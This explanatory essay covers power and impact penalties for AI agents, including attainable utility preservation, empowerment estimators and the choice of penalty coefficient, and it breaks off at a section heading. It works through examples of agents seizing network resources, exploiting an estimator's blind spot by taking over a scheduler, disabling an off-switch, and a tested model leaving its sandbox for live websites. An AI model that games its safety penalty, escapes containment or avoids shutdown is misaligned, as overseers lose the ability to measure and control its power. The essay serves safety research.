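# How the weight on a power or impact penalty leads an AI agent to exploit errors in the penalty estimate

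## Power, attainable utility and the penalised objective

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward to discourage it from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward only for clean floors has no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its path. Designers can't list every object the robot must not break, so they penalise large changes of any kind. A power penalty similarly discourages large increases in what the agent is able to do. In both cases, a learned model usually computes the penalty, and it makes mistakes. Designers also choose how heavily the penalty counts against the task reward, and this weight determines how much the agent gains from each mistake.

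The worry behind power penalties is that power helps with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this for environments with certain symmetries, where most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. They also caution that learned agents rarely behave optimally, and that the theorems do not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He points out that money would help most people with their goals, yet most people do not rob banks, so proving that power is useful is far from proving that agents will pursue it to the point of catastrophe. A penalty can be worth having on the much weaker claim that some agents will sometimes gain more power than their designers intended.

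### Rewards, policies and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action at each step, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

The action-value function, Q(s,a), is the total discounted reward the agent collects if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Suppose a delivery robot is in a corridor with a parcel. It earns 1 for delivering the parcel, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. It can take a master key from a hook and cut through a storeroom, or it can go through a fire door that locks behind it. Either route completes the delivery in one step, so Q is 1 for both. If the robot waits, it earns nothing now and can deliver the parcel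 on the next step, so the Q-value of waiting is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The task reward alone gives the key and the fire door the same value, although the key also lets the robot open every room in the building.

### Power and empowerment

Swap the delivery for another goal, say watering the plants in the greenhouse. The value the robot could obtain for that goal, if it pursued the goal from its present state, is its attainable utility for the goal. Power is the average of attainable utility over many goals. In the notation of Turner and colleagues,

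POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V\*\_R(s) − R(s)],

where R is a reward function drawn at random and V\*\_R(s) is the best total the agent can reach from s under that reward function. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for where the agent already stands, which it cannot influence. The factor in front stops the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

For example, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent permanently stuck in one state has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states gets the higher of two draws, which averages 2/3. With three such states, the average is 3/4. Each additional state increases the agent's power, but by less than the one before.

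A state's measured power depends on which goals are averaged. If the only goal is "be switched off", the switched-off state has the most power. The definition also assumes that the agent acts optimally for every goal, which Turner and colleagues show can be counterintuitive: some policy has a person pick the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that person has the power to win the lottery. Designers want to limit true power, the agent's actual ability to achieve a range of goals from a state.

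Empowerment, a measure from information theory, is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and its future states, or roughly how much the agent's choice of action can determine about what happens next. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, so four reachable states give two bits. Power measures how well the agent would do on a goal drawn at random, whereas empowerment measures how many distinguishable futures the agent can choose between, regardless of their value for any goal.

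The two measures can disagree. Empowerment needs a fixed horizon, and Turner and colleagues construct a state whose empowerment keeps changing depending on whether the number of steps in the horizon is odd or even. Empowerment remains popular, partly because it needs no list of goals. For instance, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures a person's loss of agency by the fall in their empowerment.

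### The AUP reward

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises changes in attainable utility for a set of auxiliary goals. The comparison point is the no-op, the action of doing nothing:

R\_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,no-op)| / SCALE(s)

R is the task reward and each Qᵢ is the action-value function for one auxiliary goal. The penalty coefficient, λ, multiplies the penalty before the subtraction. SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s,no-op), and it keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary goals. These goals need not include anything the designers care about. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) explains the hope that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one. He acknowledges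 that the thesis contains no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

Suppose the robot in the corridor has two auxiliary goals, watering the greenhouse and sorting letters in the mailroom. If it waits, its attainable utilities are 4 and 6, so the scale is 10. Taking the key raises the greenhouse figure to 7, since the greenhouse is normally locked, and lowers the mailroom figure to 5, since the storeroom lies in the wrong direction. The absolute changes are 3 and 1, so the penalty is 4/10 = 0.4. With λ = 0.5, the reward for this route is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Taking the fire door lowers the attainable utilities to 2 and 5, which gives a penalty of 0.3 and a reward of 0.85. The two routes no longer tie, and the robot takes the fire door.

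Turner and colleagues penalise gains in attainable utility as well as losses. Suppose an agent predicts that doing nothing will lead to its shutdown. Hiding from the people who want to switch it off raises its attainable utility for nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) writes this family of penalties as a weighted sum, over goals, of a function f of the change in value. If f takes the absolute value, the result is a difference penalty, the form AUP uses. If f leaves the change as it is, positive or negative, the result is a signed penalty. A level penalty instead penalises the power of the state itself, without comparing it to anything. Minimising empowerment, which Dario Amodei and co-authors considered in 2016, is a level penalty.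 The three forms give the following values for the robot, with every entry divided by the same scale of 10.

| Action | Attainable utility (greenhouse, mailroom) | Difference penalty | Signed penalty | Level penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (no-op) | 4, 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Take the key | 7, 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Use the fire door | 2, 5 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

Under the signed penalty, the fire door scores 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.15, more than the reward for the whole task, because the robot gets a bonus for shutting itself out. The level penalty penalises even waiting, since it counts abilities the robot had before it did anything. For this one choice, the signed and level penalties rank the actions identically, because each level figure is the signed figure plus 1.0, but over time the two penalties differ. A robot that keeps the key incurs the signed penalty only once, when it takes the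 key, because from then on doing nothing also means having the key. It incurs the level penalty at every step until it puts the key back.

### Why the penalty is an estimate

All the figures above came from nowhere. A real agent has to get its Qᵢ values from somewhere, and an exact Q-value requires the best possible behaviour for that goal, from that state, over the whole future. In a small grid world the agent can learn the values by trial and error. It keeps a table of guesses and, after each step from s to s′, nudges one entry:

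Qᵢ(s,a) ← Qᵢ(s,a) + α × [Rᵢ(s,a) + γ × maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′,a′) − Qᵢ(s,a)]

The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference to close. Turner and colleagues prove that the AUP penalty converges under this procedure, on the standard assumption that the agent never stops exploring. Their agents trained for only 6,000 episodes, and even on tiny grids performance fell as γ approached 1, because values that reach further into the future take more samples to learn.

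Large environments have too many states to visit, so the agent needs a model that generalises from the states it has seen and extrapolates values for unfamiliar ones. If the model learns what a decent but imperfect policy would achieve, its values will tend to be too low, because a better policy could achieve more from the same state. Some designs also make the penalty depend on the agent's own beliefs. The penalty in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) is an average absolute change in expected auxiliary utility, with the expectation taken over the agent's beliefs about the state, so a false belief directly affects the penalty.

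The penalty estimator is the model or value function that computes the penalty, and its output is the estimated power. The estimation error is estimated power minus true power. A negative error is an underestimate, which favours the agent because the agent is penalised for less power than it has.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) describes a current estimator, EELMA. They built it to evaluate agents and don't subtract its output from a reward in their experiments, but an estimator inside a penalty would have to do much the same job.

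EELMA takes transcripts of an agent acting in a text environment and extracts triples of what the agent observed, what it did, and what it observed a random number of steps later. A pretrained language model turns the texts into vectors. Two neural networks then learn to pick out the true later observation from decoys drawn from other transcripts, with and without the action as a clue. If the action helps a lot, the agent's choices had a lot of influence on its future. EELMA estimates this influence, in bits, as the average difference between the scores with and without the action.

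Song and colleagues measure "effective" empowerment, the influence an agent exerts under the policy it actually follows. Classical empowerment is the maximum influence it could exert. The gap between the two can be large. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, measured empowerment in one grid game fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, although the available moves were the same. A penalty on effective empowerment would miss any ability that an agent has but does not use.

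In small games, where the researchers could also calculate effective empowerment directly, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values. That is good enough for ranking states, but a penalty subtracts the estimate itself, so the size of the errors matters too. In the four-disk Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, the root-mean-square error for a state was 0.158 bits, while an agent's average effective empowerment was 0.29 bits. The method also has a known source of bias, because each score includes a leftover term and these terms are not guaranteed to cancel when the number of decoys is finite.

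The bias is visible in the paper's most safety-relevant test. The agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in to a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The estimator thus identified the moment when the agent gained access, even though it had been given no information about what a password is. But the true quantity cannot be negative, so the average estimate for the invalid entries was at least 0.094 bits too low.

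### A wrong measure and a wrong estimate

A penalty can fail even when the estimator is perfect. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant. Its reward is proportional to production, and its penalty is the mass of waste the plant releases, compared with leaving the plant switched off. Many reactions yield the product, each with different by-products, some harmless, such as oxygen, and some toxic. The system looks for a reaction with high output and little waste by mass, so it may choose one that gives off mostly toxic waste over one that gives off more waste but harms nobody. Adjusting λ does not help, because the plant stands idle when λ is high and may release the toxic waste when λ is low enough for it to run.

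This is an example of a wrong measure, because mass was the wrong quantity to penalise even if the scales were accurate to the gram. Suppose the designers penalise toxicity instead, but the sensor on one pipe reads low. Toxicity is the right quantity, but the penalty now relies on a wrong estimate of it, so the system has an incentive to send its waste down that pipe.

Lindner and colleagues attribute a side effect to the reward function if it would still occur with an oracle that always found the best policy for that reward. The same kind of test separates harm caused by a penalty's measure from harm caused by errors in estimating it. If the harm would still occur with a perfect estimator, it comes from the measure.

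Some versions of power can themselves fail this test. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the single auxiliary goal is to stay on. Disabling the switch at the first step permanently prevents shutdown, which is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at Turner and colleagues' default γ of 0.996. Yet even with exact Q-values, the AUP formula gives a penalty of only 1 before scaling. The agent could still disable the switch on the second step after a single no-op, so the formula counts only one step's difference. Turner and colleagues address this by changing the measure to compare what follows if the agent does nothing for several further steps.

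Real cases can be hard to classify. Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models Song and colleagues tested, left the sandbox in 40% of its runs on a set of Reddit tasks and went onto live websites, which raised its empowerment score. They call the score artificially inflated, which is correct if it is meant to measure skill at the task. They also describe the agent's control as genuine but irrelevant to the task, so the fault lies in the choice of measure. A designer worried about containment would want the score to count that behaviour and would not see this as a fault.

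If the penalty uses the wrong measure of power, the solution is to choose a better measure, whatever the coefficient λ. Errors in estimating the measure are harder to deal with, because λ multiplies whatever number the estimator produces, and every setting of λ has a drawback. If λ is small, the agent still gains by seeking power that helps with the task, because the extra task reward exceeds the penalty. If λ is large, the penalty dominates the choice, and the agent has an incentive to choose plans that the estimator wrongly scores as low-power.

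## The coefficient as an exchange rate, and what happens when it is too small

Imagine an ideal planner that can list every plan open to it and knows how much task reward each would earn. It gives each plan x the score

score(x) = U(x) − λ × P̂(x)

and carries out the plan with the highest score. U(x) is the total task reward, and P̂(x) is the estimated power. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed an objective of this shape, with a general measure of impact in place of power. No trained agent plans this well, but if the ideal planner seeks power, the objective itself is at fault, and better training would not help.

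Suppose the task is to process scientific data, and the agent has three options. Under plan A, it takes over every computer on the network. Under plan B, it uses only the few machines its operators set aside for the job. Under plan N, it does nothing. Assume for now that the penalty estimator is accurate, so estimated power equals true power.

| Plan | Task reward | Power | Score at λ = 0.25 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 4 |
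|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (seize resources) | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 0 | −30 |
| B (modest) | 6 | 2 | 5.5 | 4 | −2 |
| N (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent chooses plan A when λ is 0.25, plan B when it is 1, and plan N when it is 4.

### The switching value

Plan A beats plan B when U(A) − λP̂(A) is greater than U(B) − λP̂(B). Since plan A has more estimated power, this rearranges to

λ < [U(A) − U(B)] / [P̂(A) − P̂(B)]

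The right-hand side is the switching value, the coefficient λ at which the agent's preference changes from one plan to the other. For plans A and B, it is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5. For plans B and N, it is (6 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 3. The agent therefore chooses plan A when λ is below 0.5, plan B when λ is between 0.5 and 3, and plan N when λ is above 3.

The coefficient λ is the amount of reward the agent gives up for each unit of power. Alexander Turner's forum post *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020) uses the inverse, R = 1/λ, and calls it an exchange rate between impact and utility. His theorem on when one plan overtakes another gives the same threshold, expressed in R instead of λ.

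The λ needed to deter plan A depends on how much more reward and power it brings than plan B. Plan A earns 10 units of reward for 10 units of power, while plan B earns 6 for 2. Choosing A over B therefore adds 4 units of reward for 8 units of power, so a λ above 0.5 is enough to deter it. Looking at plan A alone would wrongly suggest that λ must exceed 1. TurnTrout makes the same point with household jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for an hour, and a paper route pays $45 for four hours, or $11.25 an hour. Someone who values their time at $10 an hour should still mow the lawn, because the three extra hours on the paper route bring in only $25.

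A smaller λ is therefore enough to deter power-seeking when the agent has a good modest plan. Without plan B, the agent would be choosing between plans A and N, and λ would have to exceed 1.

Some plans never win at any λ. Tending a garden for $15 an hour, for example, loses to mowing the lawn however much someone values their time. A compromise between two plans can also lose at every λ. A plan with 6 units of power, halfway between plans A and B, would have to earn more than 8 for the agent to choose it. If it earned 7, it would beat plan B only when λ was below 0.25 and plan A only when λ was above 0.75. The agent would therefore switch directly from plan A, with 10 units of power, to plan B, with 2, as λ rose past 0.5.

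### Raising the coefficient never raises estimated power

In the example, the agent's power falls from 10 to 2 to 0 as λ rises. Something similar holds for any set of plans. Take two coefficients, λ₁ and λ₂, with λ₂ the larger, and let x₁ and x₂ be the plans the agent chooses under each. Each plan scores at least as well as the other under its own coefficient:

U(x₁) − λ₁P̂(x₁) ≥ U(x₂) − λ₁P̂(x₂)

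U(x₂) − λ₂P̂(x₂) ≥ U(x₁) − λ₂P̂(x₁)

Adding the two inequalities cancels the task rewards and leaves

(λ₂ − λ₁) × [P̂(x₁) − P̂(x₂)] ≥ 0

The first factor is positive, so P̂(x₂) cannot be greater than P̂(x₁). Raising λ therefore never raises the estimated power of the chosen plan. The first inequality then implies that U(x₂) cannot be greater than U(x₁), so raising λ never raises its task reward either.

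This proof doesn't depend on true power, so it would hold even for an estimator that assigned each plan a random number. With an accurate estimator, true power falls along with estimated power. But if the estimator greatly underestimates a plan's power, a higher λ can lead the agent to choose that plan and end up with more power than before.

The proof also assumes that only λ changes, which can fail when an agent learns its estimates while it acts. In the original AUP experiments, Turner and colleagues had agents explore at random for 4,000 episodes, then mostly take whichever action looked best under the penalised reward for the remaining 2,000. A different λ would have led the agents to visit different states in those last 2,000 episodes, and so to learn different auxiliary values. Two agents trained with different coefficients may therefore have different penalty estimators, and the proof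 does not cover a comparison between them.

### When the penalty is worth paying

At λ = 0.4, plan A incurs a penalty of 4 and scores 6, while plan B incurs a penalty of 0.8 and scores 5.2. The agent therefore chooses plan A and takes over the network, even though the estimator measured the power of both plans correctly and the agent incurred the full penalty. This is the first half of the dilemma, and it arises whenever power helps with the task and λ is below the switching value. Naiff and Goel (2023) similarly warn in *Low-impact agency* that an agent may cause unintended high impact if the coefficient is too low.

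A coefficient λ between 0 and 0.5 has no effect on what the agent does. The penalty lowers plan A's score by as much as 5, but the agent still chooses plan A. TurnTrout proves that, for any finite set of plans, the agent acts like an ordinary maximiser once λ is small enough. Designers who saw a large penalty in their training logs therefore could not conclude that it was restraining the agent.

A small coefficient can still deter power that brings in little reward, but it fails to deter the power that is most useful for the task. Naiff and Goel give the example of an AI system that restrains a person because its model predicts that they might commit a crime. Restraining the person has debatable, perhaps slightly positive, value but a high impact. The switching value is therefore a small gain divided by a large impact, so even a tiny λ deters the action.

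In one grid world from the AUP experiments, the direct route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where the agent can never get it out. Turner and colleagues found that their agent began to cause this side effect when λ was small. Trapping the crate reduces the agent's options rather than increasing its power, but the agent makes the same trade, because the reward for reaching the goal exceeds the penalty.

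### Why the task reward needs a bound

The λ that deters plan A depends on how much reward the agent can get from the network. Suppose a better algorithm makes the agent ten times as productive on any machine. Plan A now earns 100 and plan B earns 60, while their power is unchanged. The switching value between them rises from 0.5 to 5. With λ = 1, the agent used to choose plan B but now chooses plan A, which scores 90 against plan B's 58. Turner and colleagues prove that, for AUP, multiplying the task reward and λ by the same constant leaves the best policy unchanged. Designers who don't notice the improvement won't raise λ to match.

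The outcome is worse if the improvement helps only with large resources. Suppose the new algorithm needs the whole network, so plan A earns 50 and plan B still earns 6. Plan B beats plan A only when λ is above 5.5, but plan N beats plan B when λ is above 3, so the agent never chooses plan B. It takes over the network when λ is below 5 and does nothing when λ is above 5. Once plan A earns more than 30, no value of λ makes the agent choose plan B, even with a perfect estimator.

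λ can also be too small because reward accumulates over time. To apply his results to reinforcement learning, TurnTrout takes utility to be the total discounted reward and impact to be the total discounted penalty. Under a difference penalty, the delivery robot receives the 0.4 penalty for taking the master key just once, but the key may save enough time to earn it an extra 0.05 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the extra reward totals 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5, so λ must exceed 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 to make the robot leave the key on its hook. With a discount factor of 0.996, the extra reward totals 12.5, and λ must exceed about 31.

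A level penalty avoids this particular problem because the extra 0.2 per step for holding the key accumulates as fast as the reward, so the switching value is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 for either discount factor.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose bounding the task utility so that the agent never accepts a large penalty in exchange for a large gain. They also want performance close to the bound to be fairly easy to reach, and they leave the penalty unbounded.

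The switching value explains why this works. If no plan can earn more than U_max, then no plan can earn more than U_max − U(B) over what plan B earns. A plan x with more estimated power than plan B therefore loses to it whenever

λ > [U_max − U(B)] / [P̂(x) − P̂(B)]

Suppose no plan can earn more than 10. Plan B earns 6, so any other plan can earn at most 4 more. A plan with 10 units of power loses to plan B when λ is above 0.5, and a plan with 100 units loses when λ is above 0.041. The bound on earnings therefore makes the most extreme plans the easiest to deter, provided that the estimator assigns them high power. Without the bound, an extreme plan might earn enough to justify any penalty.

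A modest plan also has to be able to earn close to the bound. With a bound of 50, plan A could still earn 50, and the agent would never choose plan B. If a modest plan could earn 9.5 out of a possible 10, any λ above 0.0625 would deter the agent from a plan with 8 more units of power. In the data-processing task, the designers could reward the agent for finishing a fixed batch of records overnight and choose a batch that the assigned machines can nearly handle. They would give up the extra records the network could have processed.

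Donald Hobson, commenting on TurnTrout's post, wrote that he would not want an AI to carry out a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000, and that he preferred a hard constraint to a scaling factor. TurnTrout replied that utility is bounded between 0 and 1. With that bound, the plan can gain at most 1 over doing nothing, so any λ above 10^−50 deters it.

The reply holds only if the bound caps utility at a level that modest plans can approach, so that rewards beyond that level don't count. Dividing all utilities by 10^1000 could also fit every plan between 0 and 1, but that only changes the units. The extreme plan would score 1 and every modest plan almost exactly 0, so the agent would gain nearly as much by choosing the extreme plan over a modest one as the bound allows.

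### Do tasks reward power?

The first half of the dilemma assumes that plan A earns more than plan B. If both earned 6, the switching value would be 0, and any positive λ would make the agent choose plan B, as it made the delivery robot leave the key behind.

The best-known argument that power usually helps an agent get more reward comes from Turner and colleagues' power-seeking theorems. In their main example, an agent can shut down, go left or go right. Each side has two states. The agent can stay in either state on the right, but in only one on the left, because it must leave the other as soon as it arrives. With almost no discounting, and rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 1/2 if it shuts down, about 0.58 on the left and 2/3 on the right.

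The proof pairs reward functions with one another. If a reward function makes going left the best choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states on the two sides makes going right the best choice. Every arrangement of rewards that favours the left is therefore paired with one that favours the right, so the left is favoured in at most half of the arrangements.

A similar count applies to shutdown when the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Shutdown is one of four states in which the agent can stay forever. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli prove that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the arrangements of any reward function. They add that in Pac-Man, where the player has many more places to end up, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal to die immediately.

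These theorems count how many reward functions favour power, but a switching value depends on how much extra reward the power brings. A task could favour plan A by 0.01 or by 1,000, and the count would be the same. Turner and colleagues also construct an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average over goals, so a state that is extremely valuable for a few goals can have high power even when most goals are better served elsewhere.

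Thorstad objects to the counting itself. An agent acts on the reward function it has, so rearranged versions matter only if it could easily have had one of them instead. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he was never likely to end up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more arrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

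Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some arrangements than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to specify one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. That is reasonable, but the theorems do not prove it.

Thorstad also shows how easily the count of available states changes, by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If agents would go, designers could easily fix the danger by telling them about Dreamland. If they would not, because its states are all much alike,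 then the number of available states is a poor guide to whether an agent will avoid shutdown.

Dreamland is also a problem for a power penalty. Under Turner and colleagues' definition with the same uniform rewards, a Dreamland of nine states has a power of 0.9, compared with 2/3 on the right-hand side of their example. A level penalty based on this measure would discourage the agent from entering the most harmless place available. A data-processing agent gets no reward for counting sheep, so its task gives it no reason to enter, however many states Dreamland contains. Whether the agent would gain from more computers also depends on its task.

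Thorstad also objects that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, and that extending them to accumulating resources at other agents' expense is only a conjecture. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might reduce an AI's options, for instance by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

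These objections mainly weaken the claim that a wide range of AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The dilemma requires only one task for which some plan with more power also earns more reward. Thorstad does not dispute that power is useful for many goals. In his bank-robbery comparison, people pass up some profitable opportunities because they also value other things, such as fairness and the rule of law. The ideal planner has no such values unless the designers include them in U. It chooses a plan with more power whenever the extra reward exceeds λ times the extra estimated power.

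His case is stronger for language models, which may acquire something like these values from their training data. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave moral reasons. An agent that reliably acted on such reasons would turn down some high-reward plans that the penalty failed to deter. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about how a model behaves after training that rewards it for results.

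The premise therefore holds only for some tasks. Additional computers are always useful to an agent rewarded for each record it processes, but not to one rewarded for delivering a single parcel, unless the parcel is hard to deliver. Designers can often tell which kind of task they have, but to calculate the switching value they also need to know how much reward a plan they haven't thought of would earn.

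### Units and the scale term

No value of λ is safe in general, even for a well-understood task, because λ also converts units of power into units of reward. If the reward is in dollars and the penalty is in bits of empowerment, λ is in dollars per bit. Suppose the figures for plans A and B are in dollars and λ is 0.6, so the agent chooses plan B. If the designers start recording the reward in cents but leave λ at 0.6, plan A scores 994 and plan B scores 598.8, so the agent chooses plan A and takes over the network.

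The units of the penalty are just as arbitrary, which is why AUP divides the raw change in attainable utility by SCALE(s), usually the total attainable utility after a no-op. The effective coefficient on the raw change is therefore

λ / SCALE(s)

Scaling gives λ a more definite meaning. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, and every auxiliary value drops to zero. The raw penalty for that step equals SCALE, so the scaled penalty is exactly 1 and the reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ. The value of λ at which the agent switches between finishing and not finishing is therefore 1 in each of these environments, even though the auxiliary goals are random. It would be 5 if the goal were worth 5, because SCALE doesn't adjust for the units of the task reward.

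Adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards also changes the penalty under the usual scale, even though it changes no goal in a task that never ends. Suppose the delivery robot has a discount factor of 0.9, and the designers add 1 to both auxiliary rewards at every step. Each attainable utility rises by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The changes caused by taking the key are still 3 and 1, but the scale goes from 10 to 30, so the penalty falls from 0.4 to 0.13. Turner and colleagues show that such constants don't affect the objective if the scale is the penalty for some mild action, because the constants then cancel in the scale as well. But that penalty is small, so a small error in estimating it could change the scale by a large proportion.

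Even when λ is fixed, the effective coefficient also varies from state to state. A raw change of 4 incurs a penalty of 0.4λ in a state where the scale is 10, but only 0.1λ where the scale is 40. An agent that can already achieve a great deal is therefore penalized less for the same gain. This may suit designers who care about proportional changes, but it is a problem for those who care about the total amount of power, because the penalty is weakest where the agent already has the most.

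*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) criticises AUP for offering no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety. The scale term makes the choice harder, because a λ that is safe in one state may be too small in another. In AUP the agent estimates SCALE from its learned Q-values, and if the estimate is too high, the penalty for every action in that state is too small. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the only error in the penalties for plans A and B is a scale that is 50% too high. This has the same effect as lowering λ to 0.4, which is below the switching value, so the agent chooses plan A.

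An error in the no-op values can affect the penalty twice, because those values are used to calculate both the scale and the change that the agent is penalised for. Suppose the robot in the corridor estimates its attainable utilities after waiting as 6 and 6, when the correct figures are 4 and 6. Taking the key leads to utilities of 7 and 5, so it now appears to change each figure by only 1. The scale is 12, so the penalty is 2/12 = 0.17 instead of 0.4. Using the fire door leads to utilities of 2 and 5, and the same error raises its penalty from 0.3 to 0.42 because the loss looks larger than it is. With λ = 0.5, the robot's rewards are 0.92 for taking the key and 0.79 for using the fire door. It takes the key, although with correct estimates it would have used the fire door.

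## How a large coefficient rewards errors in the estimate

An agent with a power penalty is charged for estimated power, which is true power plus the estimation error. If P(x) is the true power of plan x and e(x) is the error, the score splits into three parts:

score(x) = U(x) − λ × P(x) − λ × e(x)

The designers intended the first two parts, and the third comes from the estimator's mistakes. If the estimator puts a plan's power 1 unit too low, e(x) is −1 and the plan's score goes up by λ. That mistake adds 0.1 units of reward when λ is 0.1 and 10 units when λ is 10. Designers who raise λ to discourage power-seeking therefore also raise the reward for every underestimate.

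Suppose the data-processing agent has a fourth option, plan C, in which it takes control of a scheduling program that assigns jobs to almost every computer on the network. The estimator was trained on examples in which agents logged in to machines directly, so its estimate barely rises when an agent controls the scheduler. Plan C has a true power of 9 and an estimated power of 0.5, an error of −8.5. The agent spends much of the night getting access to the scheduler, so the plan earns only 5.

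Plan C overtakes plan B when λ exceeds (6 − 5)/(2 − 0.5) = 0.667, and plan N overtakes plan C when λ exceeds 5/0.5 = 10.

| Coefficient λ | Chosen plan | Task reward | Estimated power | True power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | A (seize resources) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 0.667 | B (modest) | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.667 to 10 | C (use the scheduler) | 5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Above 10 | N (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

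Without plan C, the agent chose plan B for any λ between 0.5 and 3. With plan C available, increasing λ from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the agent's true power from 2 units to 9. Estimated power still falls at every switch, as it must for any set of plans, so designers who watched only the estimate would think the increase had reduced the agent's power.

The agent chooses plan C only because of the error in the estimate. With an accurate estimate, plan C would score 5 − 9λ, which is lower than plan B's score at every λ because plan B has a higher reward and less power.

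The size of error that lets plan C win depends on λ. At λ = 1, plan C beats plan B if the estimator puts plan C's power below 1. At λ = 3, any estimate below 1.67 is enough. Above 3, the agent prefers plan N to plan B, so plan C only has to score more than 0, which requires an estimate below 5/λ. That limit is 1.25 at λ = 4 and 0.5 at λ = 10. The agent is therefore easiest to mislead at λ = 3, where plan B is only just worth carrying out.

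The general argument that a large λ leads an agent to plans like C has four premises:

1. Planning or training favours behaviour that scores well on the estimate.
2. The estimator badly underestimates the power of some plans within the agent's reach.
3. Those plans still earn a useful amount of task reward.
4. Planning or training finds them.

The ideal planner satisfies the first and last by definition, because it scores every plan and carries out the best. Real agents might not.

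### Does a trained agent pursue a low estimate?

Turner, who proposed AUP, has since argued that reward changes an agent during training by making the thoughts and actions that led to it more likely in similar situations, and that the agent need not end up wanting reward or even representing it. Similarly, an agent trained on a penalised objective need not want a low reading from the penalty estimator. It might come to care about processing records, or acquire a habit of staying on its assigned machines, and it would then have no reason to fool the estimator.

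This is a good objection to the picture of an agent that studies its penalty estimator and searches for blind spots. But training can favour plan C even if the agent knows nothing about the estimator. Suppose the agent currently follows plan B in 90% of episodes and stumbles into plan C in the other 10%. A simple policy-gradient update changes the agent's preference for each plan in proportion to

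(probability of the plan) × (its score − the average score)

At λ = 0.6, plan B scores slightly more than plan C, so the update favours plan B. At λ = 1, plan B scores 4, plan C scores 4.5 and the average is 4.05, so the preference for plan C rises by 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 times the learning rate. At λ = 4, it rises by 0.45 times the learning rate, ten times as much. Some algorithms rescale rewards, which would even out these increases, but the updates at both values of λ would still favour plan C.

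The objection narrows the argument. Updates strengthen only behaviour the agent has tried, or behaviour that resembles it, so they do little to reinforce a plan the agent never tries. After succeeding with plan C, the agent might learn to use schedulers without learning anything general about what the estimator misses. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly argues that a trained system does not fully satisfy its own learning objective, so conclusions about a perfect maximiser don't directly apply to it.

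Turner's objection doesn't apply to systems that choose by score. In best-of-n selection, for example, a model generates n candidate outputs and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Some evidence suggests that training and selection have similar results. The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* discusses Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A reply to the post cites experiments on learned reward models by Gao and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning and selection by score first improved results and then made them worse, at the same relative rate.

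### Ordinary noise weakens the penalty

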